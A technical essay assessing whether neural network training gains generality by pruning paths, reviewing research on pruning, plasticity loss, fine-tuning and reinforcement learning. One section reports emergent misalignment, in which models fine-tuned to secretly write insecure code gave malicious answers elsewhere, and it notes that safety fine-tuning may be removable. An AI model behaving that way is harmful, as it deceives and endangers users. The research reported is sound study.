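Suppose a network outputs $w_1x_1+w_2x_2$, with both weights starting at 0. The correct answer $y$ is $+1$ or $-1$, and either feature identifies it, since $x_1=3y$ and $x_2=y$. Under cross-entropy, each training step changes each weight in proportion to its feature times $1-p$, where $p$ is the probability the network assigns to the correct answer. After 1,000 steps of size 0.01, $w_1$ is 1.37, $w_2$ is 0.46 and $p$ is 0.99. If we leave the first feature out of the data, the same number of steps brings $w_2$ to 2.18. When both features are present, $w_1$ grows quickly and pushes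 $p$ towards 1, which makes the later changes to $w_2$ small.

If the next task offers only the second feature, the network that learned from both features gives the correct answer a probability of 0.61, while the one that learned from the second feature alone gives it 0.90.

*Gradient Starvation* (2020) proves a general version of this for two features of unequal strength whose learning is linked. Strengthening the stronger feature reduces the trained network's response to the weaker one. In one experiment, a network with 500 hidden units was trained to separate two curved groups of points. When the groups overlapped slightly along the horizontal axis, the network's output depended on both coordinates. When a small shift opened a narrow gap between them, the output depended almost entirely on the horizontal coordinate. Longer training, weight decay and a different optimiser did not change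 this.

As a remedy, *Gradient Starvation* replaces weight decay with a penalty on the square of the network's outputs, which holds back the fast feature and lets the slow one grow. But the same kind of penalty made features transfer worse in the third row of the table above. Making a network use more of the features that predict its current labels therefore does not necessarily make its features useful for other labels.

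In starvation, the slow feature never develops, like the losing paths in the neural race, so nothing is removed. The proof also assumes the linear approximation behind Wentworth's version of the hypothesis, in which training leaves the available directions unchanged. Under that approximation, the network could still learn the starved feature at the normal speed on a later task. So starvation does the most harm when the features are frozen, as when Kornblith and colleagues trained linear classifiers on fixed features.

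### What deliberate pruning destroys

Engineers can measure directly what a network loses when they prune it, but overall accuracy can be a poor guide to that loss. Hooker, Courville and colleagues (2019), in *What Do Compressed Deep Neural Networks Forget?*, trained 30 ImageNet classifiers at each of several levels of pruning. Removing half the weights lowered average accuracy only from 76.7 to 75.9 per cent, but 170 of the 1,000 classes gained or lost significantly more accuracy than the average. Removing 90 per cent lowered average accuracy to 72.6 per cent and raised the number of such classes to 637. The losses were larger than the gains but affected fewer classes.

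Hooker and colleagues also looked for images on which the most common prediction changed after pruning. At 90 per cent pruning, these made up about a tenth of the test set. Unpruned networks classified only 40 per cent of them correctly, so most were hard to begin with. In a study, 85 participants judged that 44 per cent of these images required a fine distinction, such as between two kinds of crab, compared with 9 per cent of other images. But 20 per cent had a wrong or inadequate label, compared with 9 per cent of the others. Pruning therefore destroyed some skill with unusual cases, and probably also some memory of bad labels, which would not help with any later task.

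Small weights can matter for hard tasks even in a network trained on broad data. In *Junk DNA Hypothesis*, Yin, Jaiswal and colleagues (2023) deleted the smallest weights of pretrained language models and measured the damage on easier and harder versions of the same task. Deleting 14 per cent of the weights in Vicuna-7B, a model with 7 billion weights, did not lower its score on a multiple-choice test of general knowledge when the prompt included five worked examples, but did lower it on the harder version without examples.

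Yin and colleagues then tested whether fine-tuning could repair the damage. They deleted RoBERTa's small weights and let them grow back during fine-tuning, but the model did worse than one whose small weights had never been deleted. In another version, they kept the small weights at their pretrained values and trained only the rest. They could freeze 90 per cent of the weights on easier tasks, and up to 70 per cent on harder ones, without hurting performance. So the small weights were useful because of their pretrained values, not because the model needed spare capacity to learn.

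This counts against the view that small weights are the remains of useless paths. Yin and colleagues suggest that no single subset of weights may be enough for all tasks, although one may be enough for the easy ones. If so, the universal ticket that Chen and colleagues found in BERT would work only for the fairly narrow set of tasks they tested. However, Yin and colleagues define difficulty in several ways. One of their hardest settings is answering factual questions without supporting text, so part of what they call difficulty could be reliance on memory.

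In *The Cost of Down-Scaling Language Models*, Jin, Clement and colleagues (2023) tested memory separately from in-context learning, a model's ability to use information or examples in the prompt without changing its weights. They pruned four models with 13 to 33 billion weights, using a method that adjusts the remaining weights to compensate. The table shows how much they could remove before average accuracy fell by more than 5%.

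| Task | Weights removed |
|---|---|
| Recalling facts, two sets of questions | 30% and 40% |
| Finding the answer in a supplied text, two sets of questions | 50% and 60% |
| Following a supplied text that contradicts a known fact | 70% |
| Learning a linear rule from 32 examples in the prompt | 60% |
| Learning the rule of a small neural network from examples | 60% |
| Learning a decision tree from examples | 70% |

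These results partly favour the pruning hypothesis. Learning a new rule from examples is among the most general abilities of a language model, and it survived the removal of more than half the weights, while knowledge of particular facts did not. One pruned model became better at following texts that contradict known facts, as we might expect if pruning had weakened a competing path. Jin and colleagues conjecture that a model needs more weights to store more facts, whereas a small set of weights could serve as a general learning procedure for many tasks.

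But they found the same pattern in smaller models trained from scratch, which had not been pruned. An OPT model with 6.7 billion weights could replace one with 30 billion on questions that came with supporting text, while going from 30 to 13 billion already harmed fact recall. This suggests that in-context learning needs less capacity than storing facts does, whether or not training selects it by removing other paths. The models may also contain several overlapping copies of the ability, so that many different subsets of the weights would be enough.

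### Networks that stop learning

The most direct evidence against a steady gain in generality comes from networks that learn many tasks in a row. In *Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning*, Dohare, Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues (2024) trained networks on a long sequence of ImageNet tasks. In each task, the network had to tell two classes apart, such as cats and houses. The tasks did not get harder, and each had 1,200 training images. The networks reached up to 88 per cent accuracy on early tasks, but by the 2,000th task they did little better than a linear classifier, and at some step sizes they did worse.

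In another experiment, a network learned to classify five CIFAR-100 classes, then ten, and so on up to 100. At first it did better than a network trained from scratch on the same classes. After about 40 classes it did worse, and with all 100 its accuracy was 5 per cent lower. Forgetting doesn't explain the result, because the network kept training on the earlier classes as new ones were added.

Many units in these networks had become dormant, or almost never active, and many of the others had come to resemble one another. A pruned network looks much the same, but these networks became less able to learn as they lost active paths. The link is only a correlation, although the remedies support it. Dohare and colleagues developed continual backpropagation, an algorithm that regularly resets the least-used units by giving them new random incoming weights. Their outgoing weights start at zero,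 so the reset doesn't disturb what the network already computes. In the CIFAR-100 experiment, the algorithm reset about one unit in the last layer every 200 steps and eliminated the loss of plasticity.

Continual backpropagation removes little-used units but replaces them with new random ones. This gives some support to a weak form of the candidates claim, because random units are evidently a good starting point for learning. It also suggests that a network can run out of such units.

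Weight decay resembles pruning, yet it preserved plasticity on the ImageNet sequence for at least 5,000 tasks. Similarly, *Weight Decay Improves Language Model Plasticity* (2026) describes nine models with about a billion weights each, pretrained with different amounts of weight decay and different learning rates, then fine-tuned on six sets of reasoning problems. At each learning rate, more weight decay in pretraining led to better results after fine-tuning, and the best pretrained model was not always the best fine-tuned one. Weight decay shrinks useful weights as well as unneeded ones, so these results are ambiguous evidence for the pruning hypothesis that shrinking unneeded paths helps a network learn new tasks. Dohare and colleagues attribute weight decay's benefit to stopping the weights from growing too large, which would help even if no path disappeared.

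### Pretraining for too long

More training can make language models harder to adapt, even though they normally train on a broad mixture of text rather than a sequence of small tasks. In *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune*, Springer, Goyal and colleagues (2025) took copies of OLMo-1B, a model with a billion weights, saved at different points in pretraining, and fine-tuned them to follow instructions. The model improved throughout pretraining, but after fine-tuning, the copy from 3 trillion tokens scored up to 3 per cent lower on a test of following instructions than the copy from 2.3 trillion, and about 2 per cent lower on science questions. Its overall results were back at the level of the copy from 1.5 trillion tokens. Springer and colleagues call this effect catastrophic overtraining.

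In controlled experiments on models with 15 to 90 million weights, longer pretraining made models more sensitive to any change in their weights. Adding the same amount of random noise did more damage the longer a model had trained, and so did fine-tuning at a fixed learning rate. A lower learning rate reduces the damage, but it may also stop the model from learning the new task properly.

A simple model explains how this can happen. A two-layer linear network with $d$ units per layer learns the patterns in its data one at a time, strongest first. Learning a pattern of strength $\sigma$ lowers the loss by $\sigma^2$. It also requires larger weights, and if we then add noise of standard deviation $\gamma$ to every weight, those larger weights increase the damage by $2d\gamma^2\sigma$. So, once we include the noise, learning the pattern changes the loss by

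$$2d\gamma^2\sigma-\sigma^2$$

With $d=100$ and $\gamma=0.05$, a pattern of strength 2 lowers the loss by 3. A pattern of strength 0.2 raises it by 0.06, because the gain is only 0.04 and the extra damage is 0.1. Beyond some point, each additional pattern hurts the network's performance after the disturbance, even though it improved performance beforehand.

In this account, the network becomes fragile because it has learned more, not because it has lost paths. Overtraining is therefore evidence against the idea that training steadily makes a network more adaptable, but it doesn't show that losing paths causes fragility.

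It is also unclear how general the effect is. Springer and colleagues did not find it in a 7-billion-weight version of OLMo trained on up to 3 trillion tokens. The copies of OLMo-1B came from a single run in which the learning rate fell over time, so the later copies had both more training and a lower learning rate. The controlled experiments avoided this problem by lowering the rate to zero in every run. In *(How) Learning Rates Regulate Catastrophic Overtraining*, Rofin, Varre and Flammarion (2026) nevertheless trace much of the effect to the falling rate. They found that it leaves the model at a sharper point, where the loss rises more steeply as the weights move, and that this worsens forgetting during fine-tuning. If they are right, a different learning rate schedule might prevent some of the harm without shortening pretraining.

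### Narrow skills that need broad training

If general networks consist of separable paths, researchers should be able to make a narrow network by training on the narrow task alone, or by extracting the relevant paths from a general network. Michaud, Parker-Sartori and Tegmark (2025) tested both approaches in *On the creation of narrow AI*.

Michaud and colleagues trained networks on strings of 64 bits with four extra control bits. Each control bit corresponds to its own group of four bits. When only one control bit is on, the network must report the parity of that bit's group, and when all four are on, it must report the parity of all 16 bits together. Of the 40 networks trained on both the four simple tasks and the combined one, 27 learned the combined task within two billion examples, while none of the 40 trained only on the combined task did.

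This is probably because the simple tasks provide intermediate steps. There are about 490 trillion ways to choose 16 bits from 64, but only 635,376 ways to choose four. A network that already computes the four small parities only needs to combine their results. Gradient descent doesn't search blindly through these choices, but Barak and colleagues found that its signal also weakens as parity problems grow. Networks with two hidden layers learned the combined task much faster than networks with one, as we would expect if the second layer builds on the first. But 19 of 40 networks with a single hidden layer also learned it, so this can't be the whole explanation.

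This result is mixed evidence for the pruning hypothesis. It supports a link between breadth and ability, because paths learned on other tasks made the combined task learnable. But the network assembled those paths into something new. Networks trained only on the combined task had the same starting weights, and removing paths from them did not produce the answer. Michaud and colleagues stress that the task is contrived, and that many practical systems, such as those for self-driving cars, learn well from narrow data.

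To test the second approach, they trained networks on two separate families of parity tasks and tried to keep one family while deleting the other. They ranked units by how much the loss on the wanted task changed when they removed each one, then deleted the least important. Even after the heaviest pruning that the wanted skill could survive, a little retraining often restored some of the unwanted skill too. How far the two skills overlapped varied between runs. Michaud and colleagues could separate them more cleanly by first training with a penalty that pushes all the weights of a unit towards zero together:

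$$R(\theta)=\sum_g\sqrt{\sum_{i\in g}\theta_i^2}$$

Here each group $g$ contains the weights going into and out of one unit. After this extra training, the network could be pruned further, and the unwanted skill no longer came back. Skills can therefore occupy separate units, but ordinary training doesn't reliably separate them this way.

Michaud and colleagues found that pruning was still a better way to make a small, narrow network than distillation, in which a small network learns to imitate the outputs of a larger one. A pruned network needed less data than a distilled one of the same size to recognise only even handwritten digits at 97 per cent accuracy. In a larger test, they pruned Llama-3.2-1B and retrained it on Python code. The pruned model reached a given loss with less data than networks of the same size trained from scratch or distilled from a model with 8 billion weights. The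 comparison gave pruning an advantage, because the pruned networks began with pretrained weights and the others with random ones.

After moderate retraining, deleting random parts of the language model worked about as well as deleting the parts that seemed least important for Python, so the result doesn't mean that pruning found a set of Python paths. Su and colleagues' random tickets similarly showed little or no advantage from choosing carefully what to remove. The benefit came from the remaining pretrained weights, and evidently didn't depend much on which ones remained. This also makes it more plausible that in-context learning survived in Jin and colleagues' pruned models because it was spread widely through the network. But Michaud and colleagues did not test in-context learning or measure how their pruned language models performed outside Python, so we don't know how much generality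 the models lost.

### Whether diverse training changes the outcome

Defenders of the pruning hypothesis can reply that removing paths is harmful only when the training tasks are too few or too similar. If training is diverse, a path that no task has needed is unlikely to be needed later. Suppose that each path is useful for 1 per cent of all tasks. After ten tasks, a given path has about a 90 per cent chance of not having been needed, so removing unused paths would discard most of the useful ones. After 500 tasks, that chance is below 1 per cent.

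Several results fit this reply. Kornblith and colleagues suggest that larger datasets with a richer set of labels might reduce the conflict between accuracy and transfer. Tickets from CIFAR-100 transferred better than those from CIFAR-10, and Michaud and colleagues' networks could learn the combined task only when they were also trained on the simpler ones. But training on varied tasks one after another doesn't seem to be enough, since Dohare and colleagues' networks were trained on thousands of different pairs of classes and still lost plasticity. The arithmetic also assumes that later tasks resemble the earlier ones. Even if they do, a path that is useful for only one task in 10,000 has a 95 per cent chance of not being used in the first 500.

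The reply also doesn't establish that removing paths improves transfer. As training becomes more diverse, fewer paths remain unused, so there is less to remove. Better transfer could then come entirely from the paths that diverse training builds or preserves. Defenders need to show that a network which discards unused paths learns new tasks better than an identically trained network that keeps them.

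An experiment could test this by training identical networks on 1, 10, 100 and 1,000 tasks, with the same total number of examples and the tasks mixed together. Researchers would then compare each intact network with two copies, one with its least-used paths deleted and one with the same number of weights deleted at random from each layer. All three would learn a set of new tasks, some similar to the training tasks and some very different. If removal helps under diverse training, the copy without its least-used paths should learn worse than the intact network after training on one task, but overtake both other versions as the number of training tasks grows. If the intact network always learns at least as well, the benefit comes from diversity, and removal at best does no harm.

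## Fine-tuning and reinforcement learning as selection among existing paths

Selection is a more plausible account of fine-tuning and reinforcement learning than of pretraining. A random network contains few paths that already compute something useful, but a pretrained language model can already translate, do arithmetic and write code. On this version of the pruning hypothesis, later training mostly selects among abilities the model already has. This version can be true even if pretraining built those abilities and they were absent from the random network.

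### A wrapper around intact abilities

In *Mechanistically Analyzing the Effects of Fine-Tuning on Procedurally Defined Tasks*, Jain, Kirk and colleagues (2024) studied what happens to abilities that fine-tuning seems to erase. They pretrained small transformers on strings of letters from an artificial grammar, with tasks such as counting how often a given letter occurs. In one version, the letter to count was *a* in 99.9 per cent of the counting examples and *b* in the rest. They then fine-tuned the network to count only *b*. In some of the fine-tuning data, each string had exactly one more *b* than *a*, so the network could get the right answer by counting *a* and adding one.

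After fine-tuning on this data, the network did badly when asked to count *a*. But when Jain and colleagues deleted between 5 and 15 neurons, it could count *a* again, and its accuracy on *b* fell. A linear classifier could also predict the number of *a*s from the values in the middle layers. The network had evidently kept its old ability and learned a small correction on top of it, which Jain and colleagues call a wrapper.

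They found something similar in language models that write short children's stories. The models had learned in pretraining to include a plot twist on request, and fine-tuning then discouraged twists. With one fine-tuning method, 12 per cent of the stories still had a twist. Retraining the model to write twists raised this to 56 per cent in 30 steps. A control model that had seen no twists in pretraining also started at 12 per cent but reached only 31 per cent in 30 steps. The control had caught up after 3,000 steps, so training could also build the ability from scratch, but more slowly.

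These results fit selection better than removal, because fine-tuning stopped the network from using a path but left the path intact. Jain and colleagues warn that safety fine-tuning may also add a wrapper that later training on an unrelated task could strip away.

The result depends on the learning rate used in fine-tuning. Jain and colleagues used rates 10 and 100 times lower than in pretraining. At the higher of these rates, when the shortcut did not always work on the fine-tuning data, the network did learn to count *b*, although *b* had been very rare in pretraining. Fine-tuning can therefore build a new ability when no existing one is good enough.

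### Reinforcement learning that changes few weights

In reinforcement learning, a language model writes answers, receives a score for each, and becomes more likely to write the kind that scored well. *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models* (Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) compared the weights of published models before and after this training. Between 68.5 and 96 per cent of the weights had not changed. Supervised fine-tuning, in which a model imitates example answers, left only 6 to 15 per cent unchanged.

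Mukherjee and colleagues then retrained two models, updating only the weights that had changed the first time. The resulting models were almost identical to those from the first training and did at least as well on every test. Separate runs also changed some of the same weights. Two runs that differed only in their random seed shared about 61 per cent of their changed weights, compared with 37 per cent expected by chance. When the data and algorithm differed too, 59 per cent of the weights changed in one run had also changed in the other, compared with 23 per cent expected by chance.

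The weights that reinforcement learning leaves unchanged are still part of the model, and the changed ones would be useless without them. The number of unchanged weights also depends on the numerical precision used to store them. Finding many unchanged weights therefore does not show that reinforcement learning finds a useful subnetwork and trains it.

Most models store weights in bfloat16, a format with only 128 values between one power of two and the next. Near 0.05, neighbouring values are about 0.00024 apart. *AuroraRL* (2026) reports that most single updates in a model with 8 billion weights were between a ten-millionth and a millionth. An update of a millionth would usually leave a stored weight of 0.05 unchanged. It would take about 120 such updates in the same direction to move the weight from the middle of its rounding interval to the next value. Only 1.27 per cent of the weights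 that received an update at a given step had a different stored value after rounding. *SparseRL-Sync* (2026) likewise attributes the sparsity of weight changes to rounding rather than to the updates themselves.

Rounding can't explain everything, because the software usually keeps a more precise copy of the weights in which small updates add up. Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) repeated the comparison in *The Path Not Taken*, using a test designed for bfloat16. Reinforcement learning left 36 to 92 per cent of weights unchanged, compared with at most 19 per cent for supervised fine-tuning. Most of the sparsity disappeared when they raised the learning rate, so many of the "unchanged" weights had been receiving updates too small to see. But the visible changes fell in similar places across five runs with different data and algorithms. This overlap vanished when they rotated the pretrained weights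 in a way that preserved what the network computed, which suggests that the arrangement of the pretrained weights determines where the changes appear.

Two training runs can change the same weights without strengthening the same path. *Sparsity Curse* (2026) compares the directions of the updates in separate models and finds that reinforcement learning, unlike supervised fine-tuning, doesn't move them in shared directions. The overlap that Mukherjee and colleagues measured is therefore weak evidence that every run selects the same existing path.

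### Task experts near the pretrained weights

If later training only needs to select, a crude search might work as well as gradient descent. Gan and Isola (2026), in *Neural Thickets*, tested this by adding random noise to all the weights of a pretrained model and checking whether it got better at a task. They define the density of solutions as

$$\delta(m)=P\left[s(\theta+\epsilon)\ge s(\theta)+m\right]$$

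where $\theta$ is the list of pretrained weights, $\epsilon$ is the noise, $s$ is the score on the task and $m$ is the improvement required. In models from 0.5 to 32 billion weights, the density rose steadily with size.

Gan and Isola turned this into a training method. They made up to 5,000 noisy copies of a model, kept the 50 that did best on a small set of examples, and chose each new answer by a vote among those 50. With the same amount of computation for training, this mostly matched or beat standard reinforcement learning on models of up to 8 billion weights. But the vote makes each answer take 50 times as much computation, and a single noisy copy did much worse. The models trained by reinforcement learning also improved with a vote over 50 attempts, scoring about 79 per cent on Countdown, a game in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target.

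This is strong evidence that the useful abilities come from pretraining, because the search adds so little information. Choosing one copy out of 5,000 takes about 12 bits, and choosing 50 takes about 400, roughly as much as 50 characters of text. The masks over random networks could add far more, because choosing which of millions of weights to keep could itself supply most of the solution. Gan and Isola also cite work by Morris and colleagues in which a model learned mathematical reasoning through changes to only 13 parameters.

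Some of the improvement from adding noise is superficial, however. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the 50 copies of one model scored 86.7 per cent. Of this, 19 percentage points came from putting answers the model already had into the required format, and 12.3 came from solving problems it had previously got wrong.

Gan and Isola scored 500 noisy copies on seven tasks in mathematics, programming, writing and chemistry. Copies that improved most on one task tended to get worse at others, and this specialisation increased with model size. Choosing the best copy for one task is therefore a poor way to improve a model on all of them, which is a problem for the transfer claim.

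Pretraining on varied data seems to create these specialists. In a small network that predicts the next value of a curve, Gan and Isola found varied solutions near the pretrained weights only after pretraining on several types of curve. Adding noise to the weights barely changed the behaviour of an untrained network, and it could not improve a network that had seen only straight lines because that network already predicted them almost perfectly. These nearby solutions are still different settings of the weights, like the candidates in Wentworth's tangent-space version, and need not be separate paths inside the pretrained model.

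### Whether reinforcement learning narrows a model's reach

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards uses problems whose answers a program can check. Researchers disagree about whether it teaches a model new reasoning or makes reasoning that the model could already produce more likely. Much of the argument concerns pass@k, the chance that at least one of $k$ sampled answers is right. If each answer independently has a probability $p$ of being right, then

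$$\text{pass@}k=1-(1-p)^k$$

A model that solves a problem in only 2 per cent of attempts has a pass@256 of $1-0.98^{256}$, or about a 99.4 per cent chance of solving it at least once in 256 attempts. This ability looks negligible when measured by single attempts. Suppose a test has one such problem and another that the model solves half the time, and that training raises the model's success rate on the easier problem but makes correct answers to the harder one very rare.

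| | Easier problem, one attempt | Harder problem, one attempt | Average pass@1 | Average pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 50% | 2% | 26% | 99.7% |
| After training | 90% | 0.01% | 45% | 51% |

The model is now much better on a single attempt, but it has nearly lost one of the two problems.

*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) found this pattern in mathematics, programming and questions about pictures. Trained models did better when $k$ was small, but their base models (the same models before reinforcement learning) overtook them when $k$ was large. On one mathematics test, a base model with 32 billion weights solved about 9 per cent more problems within 128 attempts than its trained version. In a separate run, pass@1 on the training problems rose from 26.1 to 42.5 per cent while pass@256 fell steadily.

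Lucky guesses don't seem to explain the base models' success. Yue and colleagues read the reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest solvable GSM8K problems and found that the base model had at least one valid solution for 24 of 25. Making the trained model's sampling as random as the base model's did not close the gap between them, so less varied answers were not the only cause. By contrast, training on a stronger model's solutions increased the number of problems a model could solve.

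Rare solutions may disappear because these methods sample only a few answers to each problem. If the model makes eight attempts, as in some of these experiments, a problem it solves 2 per cent of the time has an 85 per cent chance of yielding no correct answer to reinforce. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) attributes the fall in pass@k mainly to such borderline problems, on which training can settle on a wrong approach before the model produces a right one.

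This is the closest parallel to pruning in the later stages of training, because the model loses alternatives as it improves. But the "reasoning paths" in this dispute are sequences of text, and one circuit can produce many texts. A model may stop writing a certain solution even though every circuit that could produce it remains intact, as in the wrapper experiments.

Longer training may change the result. *ProRL* (Liu, Diao and colleagues, 2025) reports that prolonged reinforcement learning can find strategies that the base model doesn't reach even with extensive sampling. *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) tracks problems that the base model failed in all 256 attempts. During training, the model learned to solve some but increasingly lost the ability to solve others. Pass@256 can therefore stay level or fall even while a model learns to solve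 new problems.

Failing 256 times doesn't prove that a model lacks an ability, however. A model that solves a problem in 0.2 per cent of attempts has a 60 per cent chance of failing all 256. For some "newly solvable" problems, training may only have made a rare solution more common. Researchers would need far more samples from the base model to distinguish these problems from ones it couldn't solve.

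Even a clear rise in pass@256 can be interpreted in different ways. In *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind*, Bangera and Gupta (2026) tracked OLMo-2-1B's results on GSM8K across 13 checkpoints during reinforcement learning. Its pass@1 rose from 58.0 to 61.3 per cent and its pass@256 from 94.5 to 96.9 per cent. They conclude that the model already had the knowledge, which is reasonable for the 94.5 per cent of problems it could already solve within 256 attempts but doesn't explain the increase. Their better evidence is that classifiers trained to detect reasoning mistakes from the model's internal representations did about equally well throughout training. This suggests that the model's representation of mistakes hadn't improved, though its reasoning could improve in other ways.

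*New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) offers an explanation that partly reconciles the two sides. A long solution succeeds only if every step is right, so small improvements in each step multiply. Suppose a problem takes 20 steps and the model gets each one right 60 per cent of the time. Its chance of solving the whole problem is $0.6^{20}$, about 1 in 27,000, and the chance that at least one of 256 attempts succeeds is less than 1 per cent. If training raises the reliability of each step to 90 per cent, about one attempt in eight succeeds. The model can now solve a problem it could almost never solve before, although it has only become better at steps it could already do.

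### Choosing a method and combining skills

*Select and Improve* (Krishnamurthy, Huang and Rajaraman, 2026) separated selection from improvement by controlling which methods a model knew. The problems used arithmetic modulo 11, with unfamiliar symbols in place of the numbers. In some, the model was given a starting number and a list of operations and had to find the result, which suits working forwards. In others, it was given the result and had to find the starting number, which suits working backwards.

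They first trained a model with 1.5 billion weights on worked examples of two to five steps. The examples used only forward solutions, only backward solutions, or a random mixture of the two. They then used reinforcement learning to reward correct final answers. The table shows percentage accuracy on problems of six to nine steps.

| Worked examples | Before reinforcement learning | After training on 2 to 5 steps | After training on 6 to 9 steps |
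|---|---|---|---|
| Backward only | 24.5 | 18.4 | 50.8 |
| Forward only | 57.0 | 48.0 | 58.3 |
| Both | 47.0 | 60.0 | 95.7 |

The model that had seen both methods learned within about 40 steps to match the method to the type of problem. Neither of the other models discovered the method missing from its examples. This supports the claim that reinforcement learning selects among existing methods, but this selection isn't pruning, because the successful model kept both methods.

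Reinforcement learning also improved accuracy other than by selection. The model that knew only the backward method had no other method to choose, yet its accuracy on problems that suited this method rose from 38.9 to 96 per cent, though only when reinforcement learning used problems harder than the worked examples.

The selection account has a harder time explaining how models combine skills. In *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*, Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested models on predicting the results of string transformations. They conclude that reinforcement learning can teach models a new skill by composing old ones. In *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?*, Park, Kaur and Arora (2025) found that models trained on Countdown could handle more numbers than in training and build expressions with structures they had not seen.

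Krishnamurthy and colleagues got a different result when they chained several arithmetic problems together. Reinforcement learning extended the skill to chains of three to five when the worked examples included chains of two, but it brought no improvement when they included only single problems, even though the model had the separate skills. One possible reason is that the model almost never completed a whole chain at first and so received almost no reward. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) gives the same general reason why standard methods do not take a model beyond what its base model can do.

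Models that practise skills separately often cannot combine them. *OMEGA* (2025) reports that after reinforcement learning, models often scored above 69 per cent on isolated mathematical skills but almost always failed on problems that required two of them together. *Composition-RL* (2026) trained models on pairs of problems in which solving the second required the answer to the first. On chains of three problems, a model with 4 billion weights trained this way reached 69 per cent accuracy, compared with 40 per cent after ordinary reinforcement learning. *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026) finds that practice on combined tasks also improves the separate skills, while transfer in the other direction is weaker.

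If a model learns to pass the output of one skill to another when it could not do so before, training has built a connection between existing paths, much as Michaud and colleagues' networks assembled small parities into a larger one. A defender of the selection account could say that the ability to combine skills already existed and that training only made it more common. That may be true of Krishnamurthy and colleagues' model, which needed some examples of combination first.

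### Uninformative rewards and transfer to other subjects

Rewards unrelated to correctness provide a cleaner test of selection. In 2025, Shao, Li and colleagues reported in *Spurious Rewards* that some Qwen models became much better at mathematics even when rewarded at random. Random rewards contain no information about how to solve a problem, so the ability must have come from earlier training. Krishnamurthy and colleagues describe the effect as amplifying behaviour learned in pretraining.

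Gan and Isola suggest another partial explanation. On some tasks, most random changes to the weights improved accuracy, so a gradient that points in the wrong direction might still help by chance. This also fits the idea that useful abilities lie close to the pretrained weights, but it doesn't require training to select a particular path. Many of the rewards that worked for Qwen did little for models from other families, so these results don't show that reinforcement learning in general only brings out existing abilities.

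Spurious rewards also complicate the evidence for transfer between subjects. In *Play to Generalize*, Xie and colleagues trained a model that accepts images and text on simple games such as Snake, and it became better at mathematics questions with pictures. Huan and colleagues found that reinforcement learning on mathematics tended to carry over to other subjects, whereas supervised fine-tuning on mathematics often made a model worse at them. Paths shared between subjects could explain these gains, but so could more general habits such as checking an answer or putting it in the right format. A useful control would be to train the same model on the same games with random rewards. If its mathematics improved just as much, the gain could not be due to anything it had learned about winning the games.

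### Narrow fine-tuning with broad effects

Training on a narrow task can also spread harmful behaviour to other tasks. In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned language models, including GPT-4o, to write code with security flaws without telling the user. The models then sometimes gave malicious or dangerous answers to questions unrelated to code, an effect called emergent misalignment. The same flawed code did not have this effect when the user in the training examples requested it for a computer security class. The models must therefore have learned from the context as well as from the code.

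A natural explanation in terms of selection is that pretraining on human writing had already taught the models how a malicious person would answer many kinds of question. Fine-tuning could then have made this whole pattern of answers more likely, even though it needed to change only the code the models wrote.

In *Emergent Misalignment is Easy, Narrow Misalignment is Hard*, Soligo, Turner and colleagues asked why models learn the broad behaviour when a narrow one would fit the training data. To make a model give bad advice only about medicine, they had to penalise changes to its answers on other subjects. The broad solution fitted the training data better than the narrow one for a weight change of the same size, and was more stable when they perturbed the weights. This resembles Varma and colleagues' explanation of grokking, in which training favours the circuit that produces larger outputs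 with smaller weights.

The comparison somewhat supports the idea that training favors general paths, but it doesn't show that the general path existed before fine-tuning. A general solution could be efficient because it reuses an existing path, or because a small change to the pretrained weights is enough to build a new one.

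## Whether networks trained on different tasks end up alike

In another version of the pruning explanation, training prunes the set of possible solutions rather than the weights of one network. Each task rules out some solutions. If enough tasks leave only a few, networks trained on many tasks should end up alike, whatever their starting weights. A network that had learned some of these tasks would already be close to a solution to the next one, which would explain transfer. This might also be why, as Numendil proposed, well-trained transformers occupy the same small region of parameter space.

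### Ruling out solutions task by task

Networks turn their inputs into lists of numbers called representations. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) argues that networks that learn more tasks should have fewer possible representations, because fewer are good enough for many tasks than for a few. The paper also predicts that larger networks will come closer to the best representation and have a stronger bias towards simple solutions. This bias matters because networks can compute the same answers in different ways. Huh and colleagues conjecture that networks are converging on a statistical model of the reality behind their data, which they compare to Plato's ideal reality.

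Suppose there are 1,048,576 candidate solutions and each task independently allows one in four. On average, one task leaves 262,144 candidates, five leave 1,024, and ten leave one, because $4^{10}=1{,}048{,}576$.

Real tasks are not independent. A solution that recognises cats, for example, is more likely than most to recognise dogs. If one candidate in four can do the first task, and each of the next nine tasks rules out only 10 per cent of those left, about 101,600 candidates remain after ten tasks, or 9.7 per cent of the original number. Adding tasks can never increase the number of candidates, but the number of tasks alone doesn't determine how many remain.

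A solution that fits ten tasks also might not fit an eleventh. Elimination is fast because the tasks are assumed to be independent. Under that assumption, a candidate that fits ten tasks has a one in four chance of fitting the next, the same as a candidate picked at random before any training, so elimination does not help with transfer.

Transfer requires the tasks to share some structure. Suppose 1,024 of the candidates capture this structure and fit every task, while each of the others has a one in four chance of fitting any given task. About 1,025 candidates then fit all ten tasks, and almost all of these will fit an eleventh. But two networks trained on all ten tasks could each learn a different one of these candidates, so they need not be alike.

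Even if the argument is right, it supports only the transfer claim. Most of the solutions a task rules out were never present in any particular network, so ruling them out doesn't require any path inside a network to weaken.

### Comparing models of pictures and text

To compare two models, Huh and colleagues give both the same $n$ items and find each item's $k$ nearest neighbours in each model's representation. The score is the average share of neighbours that the two models have in common:

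$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{|N_A(i)\cap N_B(i)|}{k}$$

Here $N_A(i)$ and $N_B(i)$ are the neighbours of item $i$ in models A and B. The method can also compare a vision model with a language model if a picture and its caption count as the same item.

Among 78 vision models, those that did well on more tasks had more similar representations. On captioned pictures from Wikipedia, language models that predicted text better also had representations more similar to those of vision models. More detailed captions increased the similarity. The representations of CLIP, a vision model trained on pictures together with text, became less similar to those of language models after fine-tuning on ImageNet labels, as we might expect if a narrow task allows more solutions.

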